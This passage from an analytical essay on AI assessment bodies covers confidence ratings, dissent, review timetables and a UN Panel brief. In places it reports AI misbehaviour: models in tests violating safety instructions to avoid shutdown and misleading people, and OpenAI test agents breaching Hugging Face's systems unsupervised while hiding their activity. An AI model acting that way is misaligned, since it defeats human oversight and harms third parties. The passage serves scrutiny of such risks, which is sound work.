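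The approved IPBES summary calls the threatened share of insects a key uncertainty, and rates both the 10% estimate and the total of one million threatened species as "established but incomplete". Headlines left out the rating. IPBES also made the number hard to check by releasing the summary before the chapters, so journalists had to ask where the figure came from.

Lyons (2019), in *One million species facing extinction?*, complained that the estimate of a million threatened species lacked context, such as what share of all species a million represents. Other critics pointed out that the Red List then contained fewer than 28,000 threatened species, that scientists had recorded fewer than 900 extinctions since 1500, and that most of the million had no name. The Natural History Museum's *A million threatened species?*, written by one of the people who made the estimate, replies that the Red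 List covers only species that somebody has assessed, and that undiscovered species are probably more at risk than known ones because they tend to live in smaller areas. The lowest of the three threatened categories covers species with at least a 10% chance of extinction within a century, so a threatened species may survive.

The reply is convincing on the substance, but accusing critics of ulterior motives was less wise, because readers who were merely puzzled by the number may have felt accused too. Ecologists raised the more serious doubt, which concerned insects and suggested that the estimate was too low. *A multi-taxon analysis of European Red Lists reveals major threats to biodiversity* (Hochkirch, Bilz and colleagues, 2023) found that 24% of the European invertebrates examined were threatened, and put the world total of threatened species at about two million. That total is also uncertain,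 because it extends a European figure for selected groups to the whole world.

IPBES could have avoided much of the argument by publishing the four inputs with the headline figure and giving a range, such as "probably between 0.7 and 3 million, depending mostly on how many species exist". This is less memorable than "one million", but it would not have needed correcting in 2023.

### Four claims about AI

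The UN Panel's first report does not use fixed confidence terms for its findings. The ratings below apply IPBES's definitions to four of the subjects the report covers. They are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence could defend a different term for some of them. The fourth subject, loss of control, needs two ratings.

| Claim | Rating | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
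| Leading models do far better on tests of mathematics, science and software than they did two years ago. | Well established | A flaw shared by most of the tests |
| AI has reduced employment among young workers in exposed occupations. | Unresolved | Comparable records from more countries over several years |
| AI makes an untrained person much more likely to succeed in making a biological weapon. | Inconclusive | New laboratory trials with current models |
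| Some models break instructions or mislead people in tests. | Well established | Evidence that the test designs produced the behaviour |
| People will lose control of advanced AI, with catastrophic results. | Inconclusive | Incidents outside tests, or a reliable method of control |

The rise in capability is the easiest to rate. The Panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and many other tests show the same trend. In November 2026 METR found that progress on software tasks had sped up further. Experts disagree about what the scores mean outside the tests. The Panel, for example, cannot yet say with confidence whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy. A body should rate its confidence on that question separately, and should not raise the rating because the test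 scores are well established.

The evidence on young workers goes beyond the US study that found a relative fall of about 15% and the Danish study that found almost no effect. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) found that US firms that adopted generative AI reduced their junior staff compared with other firms, mainly by hiring less. The Yale Budget Lab (2025) found no discernible disruption in the US labour market as a whole. Several studies with conflicting conclusions fit IPBES's definition of "unresolved". But the narrower claim that employment fell among Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, relative to others, deserves the rating "established but incomplete". Whether AI caused the fall remains in dispute.

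The Panel writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The evidence from written tests is stronger than the evidence from laboratories. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that model steps in producing a virus. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62. The trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help, and it used models more than a year older than those in use now.

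Claims about loss of control concern both what AI models have done and what they will do. The Panel cites laboratory tests in which models violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and few experts dispute that such behaviour occurs. Experts disagree about whether it reflects a lasting tendency or is a response to an artificial situation. In its September brief, the Panel wrote that key risk factors for loss of control had come together, whereas METR judged in October that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low. These judgements could both be right, because METR based its own mainly on the models' limited abilities.

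A probability term for the catastrophic claim would be hard to justify. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts on catastrophic AI risks disagree about both how a disaster would unfold and what numbers to put into a model of it. Most research on these risks therefore describes scenarios in words and has few ways to assign them probabilities.

"Inconclusive" is accurate here but easy to misunderstand. IPBES's definition of it includes "suggestion or speculation", and an official may read the word as "probably nothing to worry about". A body should add whether researchers looked for the harm and found little, or were unable to look. It should also describe how severe the harm would be, since a government may have good reason to prepare for a possible disaster, even if the evidence is inconclusive, before it deals with a minor harm that is well established.

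### Four ways to record dissent

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to write a text that everyone can accept. Consensus text is short and easy to quote, and governments find it hard to dismiss. But experts may agree to it only because it is vague. An expert who expects a disaster and one who considers it barely possible would both accept the sentence "AI may pose serious risks."

A range shows more than a single number. If ten experts' estimates of the chance of some harm range from 1% to 40%, readers can see that the experts disagree. But readers still cannot tell whether the estimates are spread evenly across the range or whether nine of the experts chose 1%.

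An average can misrepresent expert opinion when experts disagree. Suppose five experts put the chance at 1% and five at 40%. The mean and the median are both 20.5%, which is 19.5 percentage points from what any of them believes. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer because it gives less weight to high values, is 6.3%. A government that had decided to act on any risk above 10% would act if the body reported the mean or median, but wait if it reported the geometric mean.

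If five experts put a risk at 40% and five put it at 1%, a minister who must decide today and has no reason to trust one group over the other can reasonably plan for the average, about 20%. But the body should report both estimates before the average and explain why they differ. Perhaps only the experts at 40% expect developers to give AI agents control of important systems within three years. The minister could then watch for that or prevent it.

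Structured expert elicitation is a formal way of collecting such numbers. The organizers define the question precisely, for instance by fixing a date and a threshold of harm. Experts answer privately, see one another's reasons and then answer again. Some versions also include test questions to which the organizers know the answers, and the final result gives more weight to experts who do well on them. The method helps prevent the most senior person in the room from setting the number. However, good test questions are scarce in AI. An expert who predicts next year's test scores accurately may have no special insight into disasters that have never happened, and Jackson and colleagues list getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the open problems. Elicitation therefore works best for questions that will be settled within a year or two, while for other questions the experts' reasons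 are more useful than their numbers.

A minority statement lets dissenters explain in their own words why they reject a finding. The IPCC allows formal minority reports, but *Knowing like a global expert organization* records that nobody had used the procedure. During the approval of a summary, authors may instead take a dissenting delegate aside and try to persuade them. The procedure may go unused because authors settle their differences earlier, or because dissent would hurt their standing with colleagues too much. A member could also abuse a minority statement to get a company's position into an official document. A body can limit this by requiring dissenters to cite evidence and declare their interests, and by printing a short reply from the majority.

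These methods suit different disputes. Elicitation is well suited to forecasts. A minority statement is better for a disagreement about what a test measures, because the reasoning matters more than any number. For differences in values, the biodiversity platform's conceptual framework is a useful precedent. It uses green text for "ecosystem services" and blue for the terms of the Mother Earth view, so neither side had to adopt the other's language.

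### Does consensus understate risk?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate Change Prediction* that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They compared earlier projections with what later happened and concluded that scientists had underestimated the changes more often than they had exaggerated them. In their view, scientists do this because they value restraint and scepticism, and fear for their reputation if they raise a false alarm.

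Sea level is the standard example. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the IPCC considered the research too limited to support a number. The climate scientist James Hansen called this "scientific reticence", and Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than consensus. In its next assessment, in 2013, the IPCC raised the range to 26 to 82 centimetres, mainly because scientists could model land ice better. Bamber and colleagues (2019) used structured elicitation with 22 ice-sheet experts and found that a rise of more than two metres by 2100 was plausible if emissions stayed high.

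The estimate of a million species has the same tendency. Purvis says the total number of species was chosen from the lower end of the reasonable range to make the result "conservative", and that the 10% for insects may be conservative too. Scientists use the word to mean that they are not claiming too much, whereas an engineer designing a bridge would call a high estimate of the load conservative. A body that assesses risks should state which meaning it intends, because several cautious choices together can produce a number well below what the scientists expect.

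The opposite charge, alarmism, is sometimes justified. The IPCC's 2007 assessment also described the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high". The date came from a campaign group's report with no peer-reviewed study behind it, and the IPCC admitted the mistake in 2010. The same assessment was too cautious about ice sheets because it left out a process that scientists did not yet understand, and it greatly exaggerated the threat to glaciers because its authors failed to check a source. Such errors can occur even when authors are not timid or alarmist by nature.

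It is hard to know whether experts are more likely to underestimate or overestimate AI risks. The UN Panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad earlier than many experts had predicted, which suggests that experts have underestimated capabilities. They may not have underestimated harm as much, since defences can improve too. People who choose to study a danger may be more worried about it than their colleagues, while those who work for developers have reasons to be less worried. These biases may not cancel out on a panel that includes both groups.

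When estimates may be biased, it is better to give two statements, one on what the authors consider most probable and one on the worst outcome they cannot rule out, each with its own confidence term. The 2007 sea-level projection would have caused much less trouble if a second sentence of equal prominence had given even a rough figure for the ice sheets' contribution. Shifting every estimate up or down to correct for a suspected bias would make matters worse, because nobody could then tell what the authors believed.

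### The UN Panel's endorsement rule

The UN Panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". It also writes that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

Such a rule makes sense because forty people from many disciplines could not have agreed on every sentence in about three months, and requiring unanimity would have given each of them a veto. The rule also avoids falsely implying that an expert on children's rights has checked the findings on computer chips.

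Under the rule as written, though, readers learn that some members reject some points, but not which ones. They then have equal reason to doubt every finding, including those that nobody disputes. A government that dislikes a sentence can suggest that the members never really supported it, and a member under pressure from an employer can disown it in private. The rule also fits badly with the Panel's description of its mandate, which is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus.

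The Panel could keep the rule and add a line to each main finding: "Of the 33 members who considered themselves qualified to judge this, 27 accept it, 4 think the evidence is too weak and 2 think it understates the risk." Such a count would take little time if members rated the findings privately before discussing them, as IPBES recommends. It would not show that the majority is right. Because publishing names could expose members to pressure from their governments, the Panel could publish only the numbers and let dissenters sign a short statement if they wish. It could also exclude anyone with a financial interest in a finding from the count for that finding.

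## Keeping up with fast-changing AI without losing review

A panel of forty can rate a finding in an afternoon, but outside review of a whole report takes months. In 2026 the UN Panel published first and postponed wider consultation. The International AI Safety Report kept a fuller review process and added short updates between its yearly editions. How much time an AI body has for review depends on how quickly its findings go out of date, which varies widely between findings.

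### Timetables and review effort

Oweke puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years and the biodiversity platform's at three, while Bommasani puts the IPCC's at five. The IPCC completed its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, so the gap between assessments has grown from five years to nine. Government approval causes some of the delay, but drafting and review take most of the time.

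| Report | Time to produce | Writers | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC report on the physical science of climate change (2021) | About three years | 234 authors | Experts and governments sent 78,007 comments over several drafts |
| IPBES *Global Assessment* (2019) | Three years | 145 authors | Experts and governments commented in two rounds |
| International AI Safety Report (January 2025) | "Many months", according to Bommasani | 96 experts | Advisers nominated by governments, companies and civil-society groups commented on drafts |
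| UN Panel's preliminary report (July 2026) | About three months | 40 members | The Panel left wider consultation for later |

The Safety Report saves time by accepting work that no journal has reviewed. Bommasani explains that its writers judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods and limits. Even so, a yearly edition proved too slow. The writers explained that important changes in AI could happen within months or even weeks. They published a first Key Update in October 2025, on new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and a second in November, on technical safeguards and risk management. The next full edition followed in February 2026. The updates were a sensible addition, but readers waited more than eight months for the first and then received three publications in under four months.

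The UN Panel worked faster still. It first met in March 2026, and co-chair Maria Ressa said at the launch that members wrote the report in about a month and a half, according to a machine transcript published by the United Nations. Ressa called its contents "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. A short deadline probably keeps more of these findings out, because members with six weeks to agree will tend to omit a disputed finding they might have settled in six months.

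The haste also led to small errors. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists 386 references, but several works appear twice, and two entries with different authors and titles give the same web address, so at least one of them is wrong. The chart of test scores has two titles, one ending in April 2026 and the other in May. None of these errors affects a main finding, but an outside reader given a week would have caught them.

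Review may take less time than the IPCC's timetable suggests. The IPCC's 234 authors faced about 333 comments each. If the UN Panel's members had received as many and spent ten minutes on each comment, each member would have needed about 56 hours. That would take nine weeks at 15% of a working week, the share IPBES asks of its lead authors, or a week and a half full time. Reviewers also need time to read, but much of the delay comes from relying on busy volunteers. A body could avoid some of it by paying employers to release authors for a few weeks.

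### The arithmetic of ageing

METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks.

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over *T* months. The table compares METR's November estimate with a doubling time of seven months, the slow end of the range in the UN Panel's report.

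| Age of the evidence | Growth if *d* = 3.6 months | Growth if *d* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 36 months | 1,000 times | 35 times |

A three-year assessment would thus describe models that could handle one-hour tasks, but by the time it was published, models could handle tasks of 35 hours at the slower rate or 1,000 hours at the faster rate. Over six and a half years, the faster rate would multiply task length by more than three million, which is a good reason not to extend the formula that far.

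People also use a report until the next one replaces it, so the interval between reports matters as much as the time spent on review. If a body publishes once a year without review, its figures are 12 months old just before the next edition, and at the faster rate task length has grown tenfold by then. If it publishes every six months and spends three months on review, its figures are at most nine months old, by which time task length has grown by a factor of 5.7. For figures like these, two reviewed updates a year keep readers better informed than one unreviewed report, though they take more work.

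Rushing to update a figure makes little sense when the figure is very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in early 2026. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress if time horizons double every 3.6 months.

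METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis and allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and the reanalysis did not test for the bias this would cause. An assessment body could therefore state the doubling time with some confidence and give the current horizon only as a wide range.

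### Why task length is not risk

A model with a ten-hour time horizon is not ten times as dangerous as one with a one-hour horizon, and it may not be ten times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

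METR's tasks also differ from most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI in METR's November tests, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam did not compare METR's actual measurements with the companies' data, but a ministry planning for AI's effects on real work may well be using such extrapolations.

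Even the effect on AI research is hard to derive from the trend in time horizons. METR (2026) points out that converting a time horizon into a research speedup requires measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output.

The harm a model can do depends on more than its abilities. Suppose a new model can carry out a two-day attack on a hospital's computers, while its predecessor could do only two hours of the work. The damage will depend on whether criminals can get the model, whether its safeguards hold and whether the hospital has fixed the flaws the attack exploits. The hospital's staff may be using the same model to find those flaws. Risk may barely change as models complete longer tasks, then jump when a model can do the one step that used to require an expert.

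### Which findings keep

Statements about what AI cannot do go out of date soonest. A statement that AI agents cannot complete a task becomes false once a later model can, while a finding that AI can do something, such as discover a serious flaw in an operating system, remains true. Outdated statements about what AI cannot do are also the most dangerous to leave uncorrected, because a government may rely on them when it decides that it has time to wait.

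A test score near the maximum can become outdated while staying nearly correct. The UN Panel reported that the best models answered about 95% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a science test. Later models can raise that score by only about five points, however much they improve, so the test stops measuring their progress. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes how researchers replace such "saturated" tests with harder ones. An assessment body then has to start a new series of scores, and readers may mistake the lower scores on the new test for a decline in ability.

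Figures on who owns computing power can usually wait a year, and findings about causes can often wait longer. For example, the Panel explains that chatbots flatter users partly because people prefer answers that agree with them, and this will remain a problem as long as developers train models on people's preferences. Its explanation of why tests mislead, such as that models may have memorized the answers, should also remain useful after the test scores are out of date. Authors could give these subjects a full year of review and lose little.

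### The July report five months later

The UN Panel's summary predicted that agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days. They also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization tasks, whereas the Panel had reported that agents still did worse than people on eight-hour research tasks.

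The Panel's doubling time, a range of four to seven months, held up better. At four months, task length grows eightfold in a year, compared with tenfold at METR's new estimate. At seven months, it grows only 3.3-fold. The width of the range was a bigger problem than its age, because readers could not tell which end to plan for.

The Panel could also have used a faster estimate. In January 2026, METR (2026) had put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record, about 131 days since 2023, and 89 days (2.9 months) since 2024. The Panel's range fits the first two figures. The report should have mentioned the third as well, with the starting date beside each figure. Leaving the 89-day figure out of a headline was defensible, since a shorter period contains fewer models and gives a noisier trend, and METR's November estimate of the doubling time is longer.

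Some events happen too quickly for a yearly report to follow, and it probably should not try. Ressa said the Panel's numbers ran through May. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June a US export-control order forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. A reporter at the launch on 1 July said the government had restored them the night before.

### The Himalayan glaciers and the review of 2010

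Slow review doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The chapter on Asia in the IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly gave 2035 as the date by which the Himalayan glaciers would be lost. It cited a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 *New Scientist* article on the views of an Indian glaciologist. The chapter also said that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, although the first figure is more than ten times their area. A 1996 paper for UNESCO gives the same two areas for all glaciers outside the polar regions, but with the year 2350, so somebody may have swapped the digits.

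The passage had gone through the IPCC's normal review. The Japanese government asked how certain the statement was, and the authors replied that they had made appropriate revisions. Another reviewer pointed to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the region were growing. The authors replied that they had been unable to obtain the papers, and the sentence stayed in.

The IPCC took almost three years to correct the error. In November 2009 the Indian government published a paper that disputed claims of unusually rapid melting, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Glaciologists then traced the date to its sources, and in January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret. The error was in one paragraph of a regional chapter and did not appear in the summary for policymakers, but the delay and the chair's response made it a scandal.

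Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010 the council reported that the assessment process was successful overall but needed reform. Drafts of the 2007 assessment had attracted about 90,000 comments, and the council concluded that authors could not give all of them equal attention. It recommended that review editors pick out the most important comments, that authors answer those in writing, and that editors have more authority to ensure they do. It also asked the IPCC to mark sources that no journal had reviewed, limit the chair to one assessment, adopt a conflict-of-interest policy and create a small executive committee to act between governments' yearly meetings. In 2011 the IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors.

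The glacier case weakens the argument for keeping every round of review. The authors had already failed to act on the right comments, so a second or third round would not have helped. One person told to trace every date and number to its original source would probably have found the mistake in a day. An AI body with only a few weeks should use them for that kind of check and for written answers to the 50 or so most important comments. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN Panel to publish its responses to experts' feedback, which would show whether it had answered those comments.

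### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to set a cut-off date for evidence. The first Safety Report covered evidence up to 5 December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced much better test results from a new model, o3, and Bengio added a short note about them instead of reopening the text. With a firm cut-off, a report can look old on the day it appears. One date for the whole report is also not enough, because a study published last week may describe models from two years ago. At the UN Panel's launch, Bengio said that studies of AI and jobs take one or two years. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows 32-fold in 18 months. Each finding should therefore give the date of the study and the date of the models it covers.

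A body can also combine a slow core report with fast briefs, as the UN Panel has done since September 2026. Oweke warns that the Panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual report, and readers may not notice because both carry the same 40 names. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested that working groups publish half-yearly and special reports as preliminary drafts, then issue final versions after consulting the wider committee. This releases evidence early, but newspapers will quote the draft and few readers will return for the final version. A brief should at least state on its first page who reviewed it and for how long.

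Living documents go further, because authors revise them whenever the evidence changes. The World Health Organization's guideline on drugs for COVID-19 was one example. In November 2020 the WHO advised against the antiviral remdesivir, and in April 2022, after new trials, it recommended the drug for patients with mild illness but a high risk of hospitalization. Each version had a number and a date, so doctors could see what had changed.

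Living documents need permanent staff, and lobbyists can try to influence them at any time. Frequent updates also make chance findings more likely. If researchers test for an effect that does not exist at each of five successive updates as data accumulate, using the usual 5% threshold, they have about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. Old figures can also change when the method does. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models were the same. A version history therefore has to record whether a figure changed because of new developments or because it was measured differently.

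A living document needs rules about when to revise it. Reasonable triggers would be:

- Two independent teams publish estimates outside the range the body gave for a main finding.
- An incident causes serious harm, or defeats a safeguard that the body had described as effective.
- A journal retracts, or its authors correct, a source behind a main finding.

Someone outside the drafting team should decide within a week whether a trigger applies, and publish the decision even if none does. METR's figure of 3.6 months lies outside the UN Panel's range, but it comes from one team, and ErnestScribbler's check used the same data. Under these rules it would justify a dated note beside the old figure but not a new brief. No list of triggers can cover every surprise, and a company that knows the rules might time an announcement to set off a trigger or avoid one. The co-chairs should therefore be able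 to order an update for other reasons, which they would have to publish.

To publish quickly, a body needs reviewers who are ready before a draft arrives. It could recruit about 60, check them for conflicts of interest in advance and pay them to respond within ten working days. A small group of paid reviewers may grow too friendly with the authors, so the body should replace a third of them each year and add at least one newcomer to every review.

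### Too many papers

An AI body also has to find the important studies among a growing number of weak ones. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computing post papers on the preprint server arXiv before journals review them. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and its moderators had been seeing more thin papers of narrow scope. In response to AI, arXiv set a stopgap limit of two papers a month per submitter from 1 October, announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152.

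The limit may help the server's moderators, but it does little for an assessment body, since researchers can take turns submitting or post their work elsewhere. AI can help sort the papers. The UN Panel reports that AI-assisted screening may have cut the workload of literature reviews by about 60% in some settings, though the study it cites appeared in a dentistry journal. A tool that learns from earlier choices may pass over unusual papers, so people should check a random sample of what it rejects. The body should also publish its search terms before it starts, and give more weight to one result that a second team has repeated than to ten that nobody has tried to repeat.

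### A sample year

The calendar below suits a body whose governments meet in May. The Global Dialogue will meet in May 2027, when the UN Panel is due to present what the United Nations calls the Panel's first comprehensive report.

| Month | Core report | Fast products |
|---|---|---|
| June | Compare last year's findings with later evidence and publish the errors. Invite questions from governments. | Correct the current report where needed. |
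| July | Publish the chosen questions and the search terms. Update members' interests, then assign chapters. | Replace a third of the standing reviewers. |
| August to October | Draft the chapters that age slowly, such as those on testing methods, institutions and jobs. | Keep one team free for briefs. |
| November | Send these chapters to outside experts for four weeks. | Publish a half-yearly update of the main figures, after ten working days of review. |
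| December | Answer the most important comments in writing. Draft the chapters on capabilities and incidents. | Issue a brief if a trigger applies. |
| January | Send the full draft to experts, governments and companies for four weeks. | Pause routine updates. |
| February | Revise the draft. Members rate each finding privately and write any dissents. | Issue a brief only for a serious incident. |
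| March | Close the evidence on the 31st. People who did not write the chapters trace every main number to its source. | Refresh the figures that change fastest. |
| April | Check the late figures with standing reviewers and publish by the 20th. | Publish the data and the version history. |
| May | Present the report and collect governments' written responses. | Log reported errors and answer each within ten working days. |

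Under this plan, the newest evidence is about six weeks old when governments meet in mid-May. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about a third in that time. Delegations have more than three weeks to read the report, compared with five days in 2026.

The plan is demanding for part-time members. Forty people who each give 15% of their time amount to six full-time workers, who would have to produce a core report, a half-yearly update and perhaps two or three briefs. If the work falls behind, the body should drop a chapter and publish the reason. It should keep the January review and the March source check, because they are the steps most likely to catch an error like the IPCC's claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

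## A worked case: the UN Panel's brief on the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps. The UN Panel's first thematic brief is about this incident, and it shows how the Panel's design works under time pressure and with evidence that a company controls.

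### From disclosure to brief

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found an AI agent in its systems. On 21 July the two companies attributed the breach to OpenAI's models, and on 27 July Hugging Face published its own reconstruction, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis from a US security think tank. OpenAI's fuller account came out on 26 August, together with a review by METR. The Panel released its brief, which it called an "advance unedited version", on 21 September, 62 days after OpenAI's first account and 26 days after the fuller one. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reports that the Panel wanted world leaders to have the brief while they were in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week.

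The Panel was right to wait for the second account. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026), a paper by two of the Panel's members, explains that the incident began earlier and involved many more agents than OpenAI had first reported. OpenAI had noticed unauthorized activity in May but did not recognize the wider risk, and it kept the tests running until July. A brief written in July would have repeated an account that OpenAI later had to correct.

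The evidence was still changing in September. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) noted on 14 September that details of many other cases involving OpenAI's agents had surfaced in the previous two weeks. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about one of these cases for months without disclosing it. A numbered first version therefore made sense, provided the Panel went on to publish a second.

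### The brief's sources

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page that summarizes the brief, lists the brief's sources as disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. Hugging Face could describe what happened on its own systems, but only OpenAI had records of how it had trained the models and what the agents had done during the tests. METR's investigators saw such records because OpenAI gave them access. So almost everything the Panel knew about why the agents acted as they did came from OpenAI or was shared with its permission.

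OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose any of this in Europe. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU's AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, so the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. In the United States, IST reports that a subcommittee of the House of Representatives requested a briefing and that a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Those inquiries could produce evidence that OpenAI did not select, which would be a good reason to update the brief.

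METR's review was independent but narrow. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) explains that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. According to Redwood Research, the review covered 26 June to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, adds that OpenAI defined the incident as the last seven days of that period. The Panel's own account of the incident starts earlier, in May.

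The reviewers also studied the agents' actions and reasoning rather than the root cause. According to The Decoder, METR has said that investigators looking for the root cause would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the causes, which could take weeks or months. The Panel's web page calls METR's work "an independent investigation" without giving its length or scope, so a reader could easily mistake it for the full inquiry that METR said it was not.

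### How firmly the Panel stated its findings

The Panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It separates what happened in 2026 from what more capable agents might do later. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it does not treat the lack of an estimate as reassuring. This is the best part of the brief, because the Panel had no data to calculate a probability and did not claim to have any.

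Neither the web page nor the press release attaches a confidence term to any finding. The biodiversity platform's terms would have helped readers see that some of the Panel's claims are much better supported than others. The ratings below are judgements, like those given earlier for the July report.

| Claim | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breached another company's systems, and no person directed each step. | Well established | Both companies and METR agree. |
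| More capable agents can be better at finding loopholes and hiding their activity. | Established but incomplete | Several incidents support it, but most come from tests at a few organizations. |
| OpenAI's training gave these particular agents goals of their own. | Inconclusive | Training can have this effect, but METR did not trace the cause in this case. |

The Panel makes the third claim, that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, only in general terms. But it says this in a press release about OpenAI's agents, so most readers will assume that training gave those agents goals of their own.

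The press release is less careful than the web page in other ways. On the web page, the Panel writes that stopping the agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. In the press release, it adds that stopping them is no assurance that people can reliably control agents "today". The Panel also claims in the release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a sweeping conclusion to draw from one summer's incidents. Xinhua used that claim as a headline.

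The Panel made no recommendations in the brief, but *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News report published by Global Issues, presents it as a call for action. The misunderstanding is partly the Panel's fault, because its press release quotes Lu as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". That sentence appears twice in the quotation, so it seems nobody proofread the release. The Panel names no outside reviewers of the brief in the release or on the web page.

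### The members' own work

The press release quotes two members, Yoshua Bengio and Qinghua Lu, an AI engineer at Australia's national research agency. Their paper, published in the same month, covers the same incident as the brief and reaches the same conclusion about safeguards for the whole system around a model. It also makes the web page's point, in almost the same words, that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

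Lu and Bengio go further than the Panel by recommending a design, Scientist AI, which Bengio has helped to develop. In this design, a separate model predicts the likely consequences of an agent's proposed action, and other software uses the prediction to allow the action, block it or refer it to a person. Neither the web page nor the press release mentions this design. Even so, the paper is not independent support for the brief. Assessment authors often draw on their own research because they are chosen for their knowledge of the field, but they should tell readers which passages overlap with their research and ask somebody else to check them.

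Bengio had also taken a public position before the brief appeared. On 9 September, in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he described the recent incidents as a preview of losing control of AI. He repeated the message in an interview published a week later, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026). He may have been right, but critics of the brief can now argue that the Panel's co-chair had reached a conclusion before the Panel published its evidence.

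### What the critics objected to

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 6 October 2026) is the most detailed criticism. It objects to the choice of case, the framing, the remedies and the Panel's lack of openness.

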